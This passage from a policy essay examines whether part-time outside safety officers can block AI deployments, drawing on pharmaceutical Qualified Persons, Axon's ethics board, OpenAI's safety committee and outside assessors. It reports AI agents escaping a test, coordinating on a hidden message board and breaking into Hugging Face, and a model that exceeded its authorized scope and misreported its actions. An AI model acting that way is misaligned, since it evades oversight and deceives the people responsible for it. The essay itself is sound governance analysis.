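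Copying the protection from dismissal would do less for a contractor. The client can let her contract expire without giving a reason, and she would struggle to prove that her advice was the cause. The Qualified Person is less vulnerable to this, even without any protection in the directive, because dismissing her doesn't get the company's batch released.

### Medical devices, including medical AI

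Makers of medical devices in the EU need a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This requirement already applies to some AI, because software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment usually counts as a medical device.

Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 normally requires a device maker to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance inside its organization. A company with fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets of no more than €10 million can use an outsider, who must be permanently and continuously at its disposal, as a Qualified Person must be. The person needs a relevant degree and one year of experience, or four years of experience without the degree.

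Suppose a company with a dozen staff makes software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its contractor must ensure that someone checks each device properly before release, that the technical documents stay up to date, and that the company monitors the product in use and reports serious incidents. The regulation also protects her from any disadvantage within the company for doing this properly and, unlike most laws, says plainly that this applies whether or not she is an employee.

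Yet the regulation doesn't require her signature on each release, so the company can ship an update while she is still worried about it, though doing so may well break the rules on checking devices. The more reliable barrier is the notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to certify devices. Most diagnostic software needs a notified body's approval, and the maker has to go back to it before making significant changes.

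This contractor therefore has more power than a data protection officer and less than a Qualified Person. She works for the maker, so a hospital that buys the stroke software doesn't need her agreement to use it on patients it wasn't designed for.

### What the veto depends on

The Qualified Person's power seems to come from five features of the medicines system, and a private contract could copy some of them more easily than others.

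| Feature | A batch of medicine | The lender's AI agent | Could a contract supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined release event | The batch leaves quarantine | The launch is obvious, but later changes may not be | Yes |
| Standard set in advance | The marketing licence sets tests and limits | Usually none | Yes, for problems people can foresee |
| Legal bar | Selling an uncertified batch breaks the law | None | Only if an outsider enforces it |
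| Personal liability | She can be suspended | She may lose a client | Barely |
| Inspector | The regulator can enter and read the register | Usually none for this purpose | Partly |

The release event is the easiest to copy. The lender and its officer could agree that any change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or its loan limits creates a new version. They could also agree that the release software will run only versions with her digital signature, so that each new version, like the cream, has to wait for her.

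A drug company may release hundreds of similar batches a year, so losing one is a nuisance but rarely a disaster. The lender launches its agent once, and a refusal could upend the year's plans. The lender could make each refusal less disruptive by launching in stages, perhaps with 2% of applications, then 10%, then half, with a separate certificate for each. The officer could then hold the agent at 10% while someone investigates the issue with seasonal workers, and the head of lending would still have a working product to show the board.

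Somebody other than the officer needs to approve the standard. The board could set the tests and the largest acceptable gap between groups months before the launch, when nobody knows what the results will be. The officer would then certify each version against them, and if one failed, she could tell the head of lending that she isn't allowed to sign. Valsartan is a reason to add a clause letting her hold a version for a serious problem that the tests didn't cover. She would have to defend that kind of refusal on its merits, so the board should probably rule on it within a few days.

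The legal bar is much harder to copy. If only the lender and the officer have signed the contract, the lender can break it, pay any damages, and keep the agent running. The chief executive can also order the engineers to remove the signature check. The lender therefore needs to make its promise to someone it can't dismiss.

The lender's bank would be a good candidate. Many lenders borrow from a bank to fund their loans, and the bank lends only against loans that meet agreed criteria. One criterion could be that the officer had certified any version of the agent used to approve a loan. The lender could still run an uncertified version, but it would have to fund those loans with its own money, and it couldn't drop the rule without the bank's consent. Banks that lend this way often send people to examine the loan files, who could also check the officer's register. This comes fairly close to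 a veto and requires no new law.

The weakness is that the bank wants the agent's loans to be repaid, and wrongly declining a seasonal worker creates no loan that could go unpaid. The bank might happily accept a standard that didn't mention declined applicants, or waive the standard when the lender asked. Unlike medicines regulators, which have a duty to patients, a private enforcer protects the public only as far as their interests coincide. The lender's officer might do better to look for a large investor or business partner that a discrimination scandal would embarrass.

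Personal liability is the hardest feature to reproduce by contract. The lender could make the officer pay for bad approvals, but she would probably insist on the usual cap or buy insurance. A Qualified Person risks losing her right to practise, which clients neither grant nor can promise to protect. Until a professional body or regulator can bar an AI safety officer from working for any client, she will have less reason than a Qualified Person to refuse approval, and clients who want a more lenient officer will find it easier to hire one.

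## Have part-time outsiders ever stopped an AI system?

Part-time outsiders have delayed AI releases at OpenAI at least twice. In 2019 another group of outsiders helped persuade Axon, which makes police body cameras, to hold off on face recognition for about six years. None of them was a contracted safety officer, and there seems to be no published case of such an officer blocking a deployment. The people in the nearest cases had more public standing or legal backing than the lender's officer would have.

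### Why the missing case proves little

As with auditors and Qualified Persons, successful refusals mostly go unseen. If the officer persuades the head of lending to hold the agent back, the lender has no reason to announce it, and the officer's confidentiality clause would probably stop her from disclosing it.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that Axon's outside advisers could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but had to keep what they knew confidential if Axon never brought it to production. So if the board talked Axon out of a product before anyone outside had heard of it, the public would not find out.

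Cases have also had few chances to become public, since Alexander and Reavis proposed the safety version of the job only in 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 contracted officers each stop one deployment every two years, and one stop in a thousand reaches the press. The public would then hear of about one case every four years, even though officers were stopping 250 deployments a year.

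The lack of published examples is slight evidence against such refusals being common. Providers like to publish success stories, and Virtova thinks buyers should ask candidates whether they have ever switched off a live system. If many candidates had a good answer, some would probably advertise it, although cancelling a client's product may not attract new clients.

There doesn't seem to be a published case of a client overruling or dropping a contracted AI safety officer either. Failures by compliance chiefs and laboratory directors came to light largely because inspectors visited or prosecutors brought charges. Nobody inspects AI safety officers, so their failures may be about as hard to find as their successes.

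### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018. By June 2019 it had eleven outside members from fields such as computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Their job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products", so they had no power to veto or delay them.

The board members worked even fewer hours than contracted safety officers typically do. The full board met three times in its first year, usually over two days, though a smaller group also held regular calls about face recognition. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, and some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. A member who angered Axon therefore stood to lose at most $15,000 a year, which probably made it easier to be blunt.

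The board members seem to have been well informed at first. Axon promised to involve them in the earliest stages of new products, its engineers answered their detailed written questions, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings. The board described Axon as "fastidious" about keeping its commitments. Axon disclosed so much that handling the disclosures took up a great deal of the board's time. The members concluded that they couldn't properly review every product, so they concentrated on the ones that used AI.

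In June 2019 the board advised that face recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. It said Axon should at least wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Smith agreed, and Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes him saying that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

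This is a success for advisers without any formal power, but Axon gave up less than it may seem. Face recognition was only a possible future product, so no sales director had promised it to customers. Axon might also have waited without the board's advice. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and larger technology companies to hold back.

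Members later pointed to another product that Axon had dropped, a new software tool for collecting data from social media. This may be the closer parallel to stopping a deployment, because the tool evidently existed, but the members gave no details of how Axon decided to drop it.

### The Taser drones

The board's next big disagreement with Axon went much worse. Axon, which also makes Taser stun guns, wanted to try mounting them on drones. The board considered the idea for more than a year, and in spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot study, in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from having to fire a gun. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

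On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to go public without first consulting the board, which the board's operating principles required.

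Smith told the Associated Press that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Announcing an idea early lets people object before anyone builds it, but Smith had a board whose purpose was to raise objections, and he announced the plan despite its pleas to pull back.

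Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they couldn't accept that Axon had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them.

Axon halted the drone program at about the same time. The vote hadn't stopped Smith, so the public row probably had more influence. The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the general outcry, but nine respected experts leaving together surely made the plan harder to defend.

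A single contracted officer would struggle to create the same pressure. If the lender's officer resigned over the seasonal workers, few people outside the company would know her name, and her confidentiality clause would probably stop her from publishing a letter. Axon also sells mostly to police forces and other public agencies, which answer to voters, whereas the lender's applicants don't know that the agent exists.

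The pause was temporary. In September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, to review "a limited number of products per year". In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September 2023 a spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and that Axon had none for sale.

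The drone hadn't reached customers more than a year after the resignations, which is some evidence that they had an effect. But it was only a concept when Smith announced it, so it might not have been ready by then anyway.

### Face recognition comes back

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software looked for roughly 7,000 people on two watch lists. The officers didn't learn about matches during their shifts, because staff were to analyze the results later at the station.

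Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may well be true, but the old board had also wanted the technology to work equally well for every group. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wanted the company to publish its test results.

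Alberta's privacy commissioner didn't hold the trial up either. The commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, and Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that the police went ahead without approval.

Axon hadn't broken a promise, since Smith had only ruled out face matching "at this time". But nobody had agreed in 2019 who would decide when that time was over, or what evidence they would need. By 2025 most of the members who had given the advice were gone, and Axon could judge for itself whether it had met their conditions. If the lender's officer wins a delay, she should get the lender to write down what has to change before the agent can launch and who will check. Otherwise a new head of lending could restart the project a year later by calling it a pilot.

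### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority that Axon's board lacked. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's commercial arm, and the committee consists of part-time members of the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring as long as the company met conditions, some of which protect the committee.

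The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require fixes and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This goes further than the Qualified Person's power over medicines, because the committee could act on a danger that none of the tests covered.

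The memorandum also addresses some of the weaknesses that undermined MF Global's risk chiefs. On safety matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. The committee's chair can't be a director of the commercial company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

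OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. The lender could do something similar on a smaller scale by making its promise to its bank, so that it would need the bank's consent to withdraw it.

The committee's approval right isn't quite a binding veto, because the nonprofit's board can apparently still change the committee's authority if it warns the attorney general first. Nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company that wants to release the models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor the restructuring, found that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only exception. The group also says that OpenAI hasn't published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders can't tell how much the right covers.

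### Two requested delays

Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

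This is probably the best evidence that part-time outsiders can hold up an AI release. Kolter was under oath, and even Not For Private Gain calls his account encouraging. The delays caused by questions may be the most useful part of it for a contracted officer. If the lender's launch needs her review and she can't finish without the figures for seasonal workers, she can delay the launch without threatening anyone, because it has to wait until somebody produces them.

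But Kolter didn't reveal which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays they could easily tolerate. Nobody knows yet what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release that OpenAI's future depended on.

### What the committee may not have known

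Authority over releases also does little about dangers that arise before them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing at least one of the models involved and hadn't released it.

There were warnings that a well-informed committee could have used. OpenAI researchers later revealed that the agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee any of this at the time.

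Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the committee lacks the staff to gather its own information. All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

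The group campaigns for tighter control of OpenAI, and it admits that much of the relevant information is private. The committee may already be getting plenty of help from the company's employees. It could probably get more, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements. But nearly all of that board's members also sit on the company's board, so they may not push the company very hard.

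### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the committee and the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

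Someone who believes this is unlikely to approve a release just to be polite. He can also question researchers in detail, which few company directors could do. His arrival may also reduce the overlap between the boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year of the restructuring the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board. Christiano could be the second, but his statement mentions only the nonprofit and doesn't rule out a seat on the company's board.

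He also wrote that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself is hard to judge by that standard, because outsiders can't verify how it has used its power or what it has decided to allow.

The committee members have several advantages over the lender's officer. They are directors of the organization that controls the company, so the chief executive can't drop them with 30 days' notice, and two state governments are watching. Their main weakness, which she shares, is that they depend on full-time staff to tell them about a problem while they can still act.

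### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The Journal also reported that the model could handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

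*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These failures make each other worse, because if an agent takes an unapproved action and leaves it out of its report, the user may not notice until something breaks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). In a statement quoted in Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), she described a trade-off in which a model that is too careful about its limits may become lazy and give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI therefore had to judge how much misbehavior was too much.

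OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It isn't publicly known who made the final decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said people need a way to determine how companies make such choices. The press coverage credits researchers and Jain. Kolter's committee had authority over this kind of release and may have been involved, but there is no public record that it was.

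The cancellation shows that a safety objection can stop a valuable AI product at short notice. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but pointed out that announcing it could hurt the company because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The stop was also fairly limited. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market, and on the same day Britain's AI Security Institute published evidence that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI refused to release a version that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, but that doesn't mean it found GPT-6 Astra safe. Companies probably find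 it much easier to hold back a model that customers haven't used yet than to withdraw one they rely on, so the lender's officer should expect more influence before the launch than after it.

But as a contractor with two days a month, she couldn't run a testing program like Jain's. Jain works full-time, and OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to her (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI said this while denying a report that it had disbanded the team responsible for those risks.

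### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 October, a few days after news of the cancellation, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the company later repeated the accusation without further evidence.

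The three gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them.
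- Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. He said he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for OpenAI to remove the access, that its IT staff failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

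Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and the three researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal. Koch and two co-authors side with the researchers, but they help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral either.

Neither side has said that the firings were related to GPT-6.1 Astra or that any of the three had tried to block a release, so this case does not show a company firing people for stopping a deployment. The firings may still make it harder to stop one. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations.

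A part-time outsider needs employees who will talk to her. If the lender's engineers aren't sure whether they may show the officer a strange test result, most of them will show her nothing. Whistleblower laws probably wouldn't cover a casual chat about test results. The lender could easily reduce the problem by telling its staff in writing that they may share anything about the agent with her without a manager's permission.

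### The new outside assessors

AI companies began giving outsiders much more access in late 2026. In September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to back away from METR, but in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The assessors examine a company's models and report on them, but unlike a contracted safety officer, they don't run any part of its safety program.

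Anthropic gives METR unusually good access for an outsider. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

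The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other companies signed on 29 September, could spread outside assessment further. One of its four commitments requires each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court would enforce it. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December.

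| Outsider | Access | Right to publish | Who pays | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No company veto, but narrow redactions | Unclear | None announced |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays | Unclear | None announced |
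| Auditors under the accord | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably the company that hires them | None announced |

Comparing these arrangements to bank examination slightly overstates their power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop doing something, and the bank can't ask the regulator to leave. METR can only publish what it finds. Its findings can make a company uncomfortable, especially if customers or governments pay attention, but the company can still release the model and deal with the criticism afterwards.

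Redactions can also weaken the reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers who can't see the evidence mostly have to trust METR's judgment of it.

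The accord's auditors may be weaker. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will look a lot like Gujarat's pollution audits before the experiment. A company could also pick its auditor before anyone has settled what some of its internal controls have to achieve, because minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

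OpenAI's assessors may have an advantage over the others because they could alert the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The assessors can't do that themselves, but they may see more of what happens inside the company than the committee's members do. If an assessor found a serious problem a week before a launch and could call Kolter or Christiano directly, the outsiders would together have the knowledge and authority to stop the launch. It is unclear whether the agreements allow an assessor to call them without going through the company first.
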